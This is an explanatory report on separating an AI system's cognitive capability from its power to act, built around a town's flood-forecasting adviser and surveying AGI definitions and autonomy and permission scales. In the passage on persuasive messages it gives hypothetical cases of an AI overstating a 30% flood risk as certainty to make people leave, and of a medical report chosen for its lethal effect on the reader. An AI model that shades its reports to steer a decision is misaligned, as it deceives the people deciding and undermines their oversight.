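# Defining and measuring what AI systems can think through, apart from what they do in the world

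## What cognitive capability means for an AI system

An AI system's cognitive capability is what it can work out from information. Researchers judge it by the quality of what the system produces for people to read, and they try to judge it separately from what the system can change in the world.

Suppose a river is rising and a town asks an AI system for help. Using gauge readings, the rain forecast and a map of ground heights, the system can work out which streets will flood (an analysis) and estimate the probability that the river passes five metres by evening (an assessment). It can also set out an evacuation order (a plan), with the care home by the bridge first and the streets on the hill last. In each case somebody at the town hall reads the result and decides what to do. If the town also connected the system to its alert service and road barriers, the system could send the alerts and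 close the roads itself, without anyone reading its output first.

The analysis, the assessment and the plan are outputs, which a system produces for a person to read and decide on. Sending the alerts and closing the roads are actions, because they change a machine or a situation without a person deciding in between. Effects are the changes that result, such as Mill Lane being empty when the water arrives. An output can have effects too, but only through a person who uses it. Real cases are often less clear, since a mayor who signs every order without reading it is hardly deciding anything, but the flood example is clear enough to start from.

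### Models, harnesses and agents

Most of the AI systems that people now ask for advice are built around a large language model, a very large mathematical function that its developers have fitted to enormous amounts of text and other data. By itself, the model only takes in text and returns text. If a clerk pastes the gauge readings into a chat window, the model can return a forecast but cannot act on it.

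Anything more needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A harness for the flood might fetch new readings every ten minutes, pass them to the model, run a river simulation whenever the model requests one and return the result. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that works through many steps and adjusts to what it finds. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

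This complicates the idea of cognitive capability, because a harness can improve a system's thinking or increase its power to act. A river simulation improves the forecast without giving the system any more power, while a connection to the road barriers lets it control traffic without improving the forecast. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring the whole system. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But developers often do not disclose how the parts of a system fit together, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the bare model would not represent the system that people use. Testers who score the whole system must decide which tools to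 allow in each test. A system that can search the internet will do well on a test of historical facts without remembering any of them, so people who take the same test for comparison need the same search engine.

Autonomy is how far a system operates without a person's involvement. Published scales divide it into levels. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a car that only keeps its lane, which has less autonomy than one that can also overtake and get through intersections. Sifakis ties autonomy to the range of goals a system can pursue, but it also depends on permission. If the town lets the system close roads without asking on Monday and withdraws that permission on Tuesday, the system has less autonomy but understands the river just as well.

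### The task and the ability behind it

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing systems, and its result is usually a percentage. That percentage depends on the benchmark as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Nobody can tell from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem, easy or hard, and the score poorly predicts how the model will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

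A tester usually wants to know about the ability behind the score. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well across a range of information-processing tasks. Robots need physical abilities too, but on his account AI deals with the control of a robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move it), not with their strength or energy use. A stronger motor on the town's road barrier, for example, would not improve the cognitive ability of the system that operates it.

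An ability defined this way is necessary for the tasks it covers but may not be sufficient. Driving well, for example, requires spatial ability among other things. Researchers also cannot observe an ability directly. Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, meaning properties that researchers must first conceptualise and then infer from performance.

Inferring ability from test scores can go badly wrong. Hernández-Orallo recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that took a dozen IQ tests and averaged about 96, within the normal human range. They had seen the kinds of question beforehand and programmed for those kinds, so the program had no ability that would have helped with a new kind. Sanghi and Dowe themselves said it was not intelligent.

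The 2014 definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks has to be, and the field had still not settled this ten years later. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes researchers for crediting models with a capability because they performed tasks that supposedly required it, without a rigorous, shared idea of what a capability was. One remedy it offers is the formula f ≈ g on A, which means that the model f has the capability g over the domain A if it behaves approximately like g there. In the flood example, g is the correct mapping from readings and terrain to flooded streets, and A is the set of rivers and weather for which somebody claims the ability. The formula is useful mainly because anyone who uses it has to specify A. A system that matches g on one river in ordinary winters has a much smaller capability than one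 that matches it on unfamiliar rivers in record rain, although a short test might not tell them apart.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, randomness in the model's output or a grading program that misread the reply. To identify a missing capability, evaluators need to see a stable pattern of failures across many similar items.

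Zhou and colleagues quantify such patterns by rating how much each test question demands on each of 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or above. They define a system's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has an even chance of answering correctly. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The question requires level 4 on the second scale, where the system has only level 2, so the method predicts a failure and identifies its cause. Differences in demand also explain many contradictory reports about what models can do. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others that are more demanding.

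### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system can also fail at something it is able to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. It lists 28 propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions without the knowledge to back them. In the flood case, a system might estimate the river's level correctly and still recommend evacuation at every small rise because it is strongly risk-averse. Someone who graded only the recommendations would wrongly conclude that it could not forecast.

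Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard formula from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply success rises around b. When θ equals b the probability is one half, and more ability always raises it. A propensity behaves differently, since too much of it can hurt as well as too little. Its formula therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

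P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The probability is high when θ lies between the limits and falls on both sides, and the factor A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. As u goes to infinity, the upper limit disappears and the formula reduces to the one for capability, the special case in which a higher θ never lowers the probability.

Their example is a system that likes red and must pick whichever pot holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so a wrong choice isn't evidence that the system can't count.

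In experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. This means that propensities affect ordinary test scores, which makes it harder to measure capability by itself. To measure propensities, they wrote questions so easy that ability would hardly affect the answers. A capability test, conversely, needs questions on which caution, a favourite colour or a reluctance to answer makes no difference.

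### Why anyone wants the separation

How well a system can think doesn't determine how much power it has to act. A town might own an excellent forecasting system that nobody has connected to anything. It might also own a sluice gate that does almost no reasoning but can drown somebody, because a float switch opens it whenever the water reaches a mark.

The forecaster and the gate need very different tests and precautions. To test the forecaster, the town compares its past forecasts with what the river did and asks hydrologists to review its plans. It also gets a second opinion before anyone evacuates a care home on the forecaster's advice, since people can carry out a bad plan even if the forecaster has no power to act. To test the gate, an engineer checks what happens when the float sticks, when the power fails and when an operator orders a stop. The gate also needs a manual override and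 a limit on how far it can open. A single capability score for each system would not help the town choose these tests or precautions, and it might make the gate look safe just because it has little cognitive ability.

Sifakis makes a similar distinction when he describes agents. He calls reasoning powers "competencies" and uses "capabilities" for what is physically or procedurally feasible, such as how fast a car can brake. "Authority" is what an agent has permission to do and to require of others. An agent can have the competencies a task needs without the capabilities, or the reverse. His "competencies" are close to what most of the testing literature calls cognitive capabilities, so readers should check what each author means by "capability".

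European law is also inconsistent on this point. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Zhou and colleagues, defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, with varying degrees of autonomy. This definition covers both a system that only advises the town and one that closes its roads. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes finer distinctions. Developers who sign it agree to consider capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what a system's surroundings let it do) when they look for serious risks. The law firm BCLP cites offensive cyber skills as one of the code's capabilities and discriminatory bias as one of its propensities.

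A more everyday reason to measure thinking separately from action is that it helps locate faults. If Mill Lane stays open and floods, either the system misjudged the water or it judged correctly and the command did not reach the barrier. In a similar case from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent can finish with the message "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. A test that checks only the end result will detect a failure but not its source. Burnell and colleagues distinguish deciding which output to produce from producing it, which they call "execution", though they claim only that the two are partly separable. They also warn that cognitive tests do not replace trials of the complete system in the job it is going to do, so a town that plans to let the system close roads also has to test whether it can close them.

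### Five components

Cognitive capability is too broad to test in one go. Five components of it lend themselves to separate tests:

- Reasoning depth is how many inference steps, each depending on the last, a system can chain before it fails, for instance from rain in the hills to the flow at the bridge, then to the water level, then to the last road out of town.
- Abstraction is finding the general rule behind particular cases, such as noticing across ten past floods that soaked ground mattered more than the day's rain.
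- Transfer is using what a system has learned in one kind of task on a different kind, perhaps carrying what it knows about water in channels over to traffic on the evacuation routes.
- Robustness is giving equally good answers when a task changes in ways that should not matter, such as readings in feet instead of metres.
- Self-correction is noticing and repairing one's own errors without anyone pointing to them, as when a system spots that its draft forecast has water running uphill.

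This is a working list, not an agreed standard. Other researchers divide these abilities differently, and published definitions of general intelligence cover more. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. Their closest match to abstraction is "concept formation", which they place under learning, and their closest match to transfer is analogical reasoning. They treat noticing errors and correcting them as separate abilities within metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Zhou and colleagues combine learning and abstraction, and use five of their 18 scales for branches of knowledge. Neither scheme lists robustness separately, perhaps because it is hard to separate from the other abilities. For example, a system that can reason through ten steps when the readings are in metres, but only two when they are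 in feet, also has a problem with its reasoning depth.

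## Choosing what a definition includes and leaves out

A town that tests its flood adviser on those five components has chosen to count what the adviser can work out and to ignore whether it could close a road. Many published definitions make a different choice. Most of them define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. They differ on whether a system has to act, or to change anything in the world, to qualify.

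People often make claims about AGI without choosing a definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills.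 It could not be settled under economic definitions, which require evidence that AI is replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other scorers might get somewhat different results.

### Cognitive but not physical

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They argue that a definition of AGI should:

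- look at what a system can do, whatever the process inside it;
- cover both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them;
- include cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill, but not physical tasks;
- count what a system has the potential to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- use realistic tasks that people value;
- describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

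Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical. They think physical skills would make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. This excludes one of the five tasks in a test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition was among the nine. The excluded task is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which needs a robot. The other four, which don't, are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

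The principle about potential leaves a system's effects on the world out of the definition. If AGI meant a system that had taken over a certain share of jobs, no system would qualify until companies deployed it, which laws, public opinion or safety concerns could delay for years. Morris and colleagues would count the system as AGI once someone showed that it could do those jobs. By the same reasoning, the flood adviser has its ability once it passes its tests, even if the council never uses it on a real river.

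Potential can be hard to define, though. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they noted that most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best work, so in practice it might only be "competent". Their principle about realistic tasks supports the lower rating, while the one about potential supports the higher. A definition has to specify whether it covers a system's best work or what most users can get from it.

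Limiting a definition to "non-physical" tasks also doesn't separate thinking from acting, because an AI system can close a road, delete a file or empty a bank account through a computer. Another of the nine definitions, by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, comes with a test in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The system doesn't need a body, but the result depends entirely on what it does with the money and how the market responds. For the flood adviser, the boundary has to fall between writing the evacuation plan and sending the alerts, which are both non-physical.

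Some researchers think the process inside a system matters too. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, distinguish functional systems, which produce the same outputs as a mind, from structural ones, which also produce them in a similar way. They class large language models as functional, like an aeroplane, which flies but whose mechanism explains little about how birds do it. The mechanism matters to them because they want to explain human thinking. A town that wants good forecasts can judge the forecasts. It has a narrower reason to care about the mechanism, since a method can work on familiar questions and fail on new ones, like the IQ-test program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003.

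### Abilities borrowed from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out physical skills, but it starts from psychology. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. To divide this into testable parts, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

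CHC theory is based on more than a century of test results. When many people take many different tests, some scores rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, will usually do well on general knowledge too. Factor analysis is a mathematical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these patterns. CHC theory arranges those abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as induction or visually scanning a scene, at the bottom.

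Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallized intelligence, are especially useful for thinking about AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes fluid intelligence as reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallized intelligence as the knowledge and skills built up through learning and experience. In people, fluid intelligence generally peaks and declines earlier than crystallized intelligence. Finding a way out of town when the usual bridge is gone mostly takes fluid intelligence, while knowing how high the river rose in past floods is part of crystallized intelligence. A language model is trained on so much text that it may do very well on tests of crystallized intelligence and much less well on tests of fluid intelligence.

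Hendrycks and colleagues adapt CHC theory into ten domains. Three of them concern memory: working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and auditory processing. Fuller versions of the theory also include broad abilities for touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, and physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues keep sight and hearing but drop these other abilities, because they want to test the mind itself rather than the quality of its sensors or moving parts.

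Some of their tests still depend on equipment. In the speed domain, one task is to say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction, and another is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The auditory domain includes how natural a system's synthetic voice sounds. A flood adviser on a slow internet connection would do badly on reaction time, even though its forecasts would be the same as on a fast one.

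For this reason, Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties. They regard it as partly cognitive, since a good strategy reaches an answer sooner, but it also depends on hardware and networks. Speed still matters in practice, since a correct flood forecast is useless if it arrives after the flood, and they want testers to measure it separately.

### A list that includes some actions

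Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions (which include planning, inhibition, and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

"Generation" is the ability to produce text, sound, internal thoughts and actions. The actions include moving a body or robot, operating a computer by keyboard and mouse, and using tools. Writing the evacuation order and pressing the key that lowers the road barrier both belong to this faculty. If testers averaged the scores for its tasks, an adviser that wrote excellent orders but could not operate a computer would look mediocre at "generation".

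Burnell and colleagues do limit the mixing. Generation covers only execution, while deciding what to produce falls under other faculties, with planning under executive functions and inference under reasoning. Testers interested only in thinking can therefore leave out the action tasks without rebuilding the framework. They shouldn't drop all of generation, though, because a system that can't write a clear sentence can't deliver even a good analysis.

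### Intelligence as success across environments

An older definition treats interaction as essential. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had collected definitions from psychologists, and practically all of them described an individual dealing with something outside itself. They conceded that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but argued that nobody could observe that intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

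To express this mathematically, they describe a repeated exchange between an agent and its environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. The best strategy is to keep guessing "one" unless the results suggest that the coins are biased.

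An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter represent as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
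- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, meaning the average total that the agent would collect if it went through the environment many times.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
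- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will continue with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so agents that favor simple explanations do better on average.

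The weighting strongly favors simple environments. Suppose E contained two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.116. An agent with 0.2 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score about 0.056. Similarly, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low Υ because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine could do nothing in any of the others.

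Critics have objected to this weighting. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that it gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. K is in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter argued that switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable computer, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter also state a more basic limitation, which is that no program can calculate K exactly. They offer the formula as a definition that practical tests can only approximate.

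A system must act to score well on Υ, but Legg and Hutter call any signal from the agent an action. A guess in the coin game is an action, although it has no influence on how the coins fall. The flood adviser fits the same scheme if its observations are gauge readings, its actions are forecasts and its reward is their accuracy. E also contains environments that respond to the agent. In one, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward each round, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. Υ adds together scores from both kinds of environment, so an agent's total doesn't show how much came from predicting well and how much from changing its own situation.

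Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success on a particular occasion. In another of their games, a questioner points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note only by saying yes. After twelve rounds any sensible player will be saying yes, but in the thirteenth round a player who says yes is shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but yes is still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The formula averages over many situations partly for this reason. A town should judge its adviser in the same way, because one evacuation that turned out to be unnecessary doesn't prove that the forecast was bad.

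### Work, money and catastrophe

Other definitions are based on results. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition includes autonomy, a system that drafted perfect plans but needed a person to approve them might not qualify. The word "work" could cover plumbing and nursing, although Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system usually produces economic value only after somebody deploys it, so the definition seems to require deployment as well as ability.

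OpenAI has not always worded its definition of AGI the same way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) still includes AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

An even simpler threshold is how much money an AI can make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that the term AGI no longer had any connection with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

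A definition can also exclude physical work but still require autonomy. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (Aguirre, 2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. The flood adviser doesn't qualify because it covers only one subject. A system that gave expert advice on every subject wouldn't qualify either if it needed somebody to guide it through each task.

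Some definitions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, refer to catastrophe. One draft of an international treaty counts an AI as superintelligent if its cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because the definition includes carrying out the plan, whether a system meets it may depend on its access to laboratories, money or weapons as well as on its thinking. No one can test whether a system could do this, so the draft relies on a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming at superintelligence. This approach may be sensible for a treaty meant to prevent a disaster, but it is useless for measuring thinking.

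Hendrycks and colleagues give such cases separate names. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure, and "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say these kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A system with large gaps in its general abilities might still be extremely dangerous in one field.

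### Whether thinking needs a body

Any definition that leaves out physical tasks faces the objection that thinking may depend on having and using a body. Children learn what "heavy" and "slippery" mean by dropping things. Someone who has waded through a flooded street knows how hard a shallow current can pull, but a planner who has never felt that pull might send people through the water on foot. If some knowledge comes only from moving around in the world, a system without a body will lack it and will fail at some cognitive tasks as a result.

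Morris and colleagues accept that a body may be critical to some ways of building an AGI, but they argue that it would still not be part of what makes a system an AGI. If handling objects teaches a system things it cannot learn from text, systems trained with robots should write better evacuation plans, and comparing the plans will show it. If a text-only system's plans are just as good, it didn't need a body for that task.

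This is a good answer to a claim about how systems learn, but a weaker one to the claim that thinking itself consists partly of trying things and seeing what happens. Legg and Hutter point out that most intelligence tests are static, meaning they pose one-off problems and do not directly measure how well someone learns. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and watches whether the person adapts. Someone with little schooling but a great capacity to learn could do badly on a static test and well on a dynamic one. A definition that covered only single answers to fixed questions would leave out that capacity.

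The remedy is to let the system interact without giving it power to act on its own. The flood adviser can ask a clerk for a reading from a gauge further upstream and revise its forecast if the reading is unexpected, but nothing in the town changes unless a person decides to change it. Such a test still omits purely physical skills, and it is not yet clear how much that matters. Burnell and colleagues say that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but that their importance for intelligent behaviour in general remains uncertain.

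### What speaks for each choice

Leaving action out of the definition makes the measurement more stable. The adviser keeps the same score when the council cuts its access to the barriers, and testers can compare it with a system that has a robot arm. Leaving action out also makes some tests safer. Morris and colleagues want AGI benchmarks to include dangerous skills, and they argue that testers can examine these in a sealed-off environment if the definition doesn't require real-world use.

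A mixed definition suits a company choosing an office assistant, because an assistant that analyzes well but cannot open a spreadsheet is of limited use. People who worry about lost jobs or deliberate harm have good reason to define their thresholds by effects, since the damage is the same whatever mixture of thinking, access and luck produced it. But effects also depend on laws, prices, permissions and other people. The adviser may save more lives this year than last because it has become better at forecasting or because the town bought louder sirens.

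Outputs are the right thing to judge when the goal is to learn what a system can work out. The domains of Hendrycks and colleagues and the faculties of Burnell and colleagues are good starting points once testers set aside reaction time, mouse movements, voice quality, and the control of robots and computers, which depend on equipment or on acting in the world. Testers can report those results separately.

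### What a usable definition must state

Aguilera Briones observes that short definitions hide their most important assumptions. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort they are allowed. A usable definition of cognitive capability has to settle at least these points:

- What is the system? It may be a bare model or a model with a harness, and the difference can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.
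- What counts as a result? If some actions count as well as outputs, the definition should name them.
- Which tasks does it cover, and how far do they range?
- Which people provide the comparison? Aguirre argues that there is no single "human level", because people differ so much in any given kind of mental work.
- What are the conditions? Time limits, tools and outside help should be the same for the system and for the people.
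- Does it refer to the best performance that anyone can get from the system, or to what ordinary users get?
- How good is good enough, and what result would show that the system lacks the ability?
- Who decides, and who can change the threshold later? Aguilera Briones warns that a company that profits from a particular verdict isn't independent enough to set a public standard by itself.

For the flood adviser, the town might write: "The system can forecast which streets will flood on any of the county's four rivers, in any weather up to the worst on record, when our duty staff operate it with its river simulation but no connection to the alert service or the barriers. It has this ability if and only if, across 200 past cases it has not seen before, its forecasts within ten minutes of receiving the readings are at least as accurate as the median of twelve hydrologists with the same simulation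 and time. An engineer from outside the county scores the forecasts, and only the council can change the threshold."

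## Deciding where an output ends and an action begins

The town's definition lets its flood adviser use a river simulation but not the alert service or the barriers. This rule is easy to apply if those are the only connections to consider. Once the adviser can also search the web, run code it has written or message residents, someone has to decide which of these count as outputs and which as actions.

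Three questions settle most cases:

- Who or what receives it? Something that goes to a person to read may be an output. Something that goes straight to a machine, such as the controller of a road barrier, is usually an action.
- Does a person decide before anything changes? A decision counts only if the person could refuse and has enough time and information to judge. If the change comes first, it is an action.
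- Can anyone undo the change? The answer doesn't turn an action into an output, but it shows how much harm a mistake could do and how closely somebody needs to watch.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare two agents to show why reversibility matters. One commits changes to a code repository, where programmers can restore the earlier version. The other sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where the effects may be impossible to undo. The town faces both situations, since it can reopen a road within minutes but can't recall an alert that has already sent 4,000 people to their cars.

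### Four hard cases

Testers can treat a search query as part of an AI system's thinking, like looking something up in a book, if it only reads a database and changes nothing except perhaps a log. Strictly, such a query still looks like an action, because it goes to a machine and no person approves it, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists fetching information from a website among an agent's actions. Testers can't treat a request as thinking when the request itself changes something. For example, some web addresses confirm a booking as soon as a program opens them, and a search for a named resident's illness gives that information to whoever runs the search engine.

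Code that a computer runs immediately has no reader either, so whether running it counts as an action depends on what it can reach from where it runs. Suppose the adviser writes a short program to average fifty years of gauge readings and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer that somebody wipes afterwards. The only lasting result is a number in the forecast. On the council's own server, the same program could overwrite the readings, which would be an action even if the council had a backup.

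A persuasive message is safe to treat as an output only if somebody can check its claims apart from its wording. A person reads the message and then decides what to do, but the system may have chosen the wording for its effect on that decision. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a flood at 30% but writes "Mill Lane will be under water tonight" because that gets people to leave. The duty officer still makes a choice, but without the information she needed. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a tool tends to choose its answer separately from how it presents it, while an agent might choose a report by the reader's predicted reaction. The discussion gives the example of a medical report so terrifying that it drives the patient to his death, which gets rid of the disease. If the system messages residents by itself, sending the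 message is already an action, since nobody at the town hall decided to send it.

When people follow an AI system's plan without checking it, nobody has really decided whether to act on it. Feng and colleagues warn about this "rubber stamping". They also point out that an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The town should therefore treat an unchecked plan as an action when it chooses its precautions. Hydrologists can still measure the system's ability by grading the plan, whether or not anyone at the town hall read it. To find out whether its officers really decide, the town could count how often they change or reject a plan, or put a deliberate error into a practice plan and see who notices.

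### Rating ability and permission separately

Calling a system an "agent" doesn't answer these questions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the word. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that a system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which some users were wrong about when they had to take over.

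Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, whatever its ability. To show this, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. They then describe it at five levels, each with a different role for the user:

- Operator: the user plans and runs the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance with a summary.
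- Collaborator: the user and the agent share out the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way.
- Approver: the agent involves the user only to get past obstacles, such as a login screen, or to sign off consequential steps.
- Observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

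They separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The proposed test fits this idea less well. A tester first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a set score. The amount of help determines the level. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one, so the level depends partly on ability, which was meant to be kept separate.

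Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology company, use two scales. Capability levels C1 to C5 describe what a system can technically do, and permission levels A1 to A5 describe what an organization allows. At A1 a system does single tasks when a person calls it. At A2 it gives advice, and people carry everything out. At A3 it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policy. A system's permission level can't be higher than its capability level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. The organization then lowers the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the organization redesigns the system.

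The line between output and action falls between A2, where a failure is bad advice, and A3, where it is an unwanted act. The company uses one system on each side of this line. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is at C4 but has permission only for A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other supports engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The company rated both systems with its own framework, so these examples don't show whether outside raters would assign the same levels.

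The capability scale also measures more than thinking. C3 requires a system to call tools, so a system that forecasts extremely well but has no tools would stay at C2. C5 requires a system to monitor operations and adapt.

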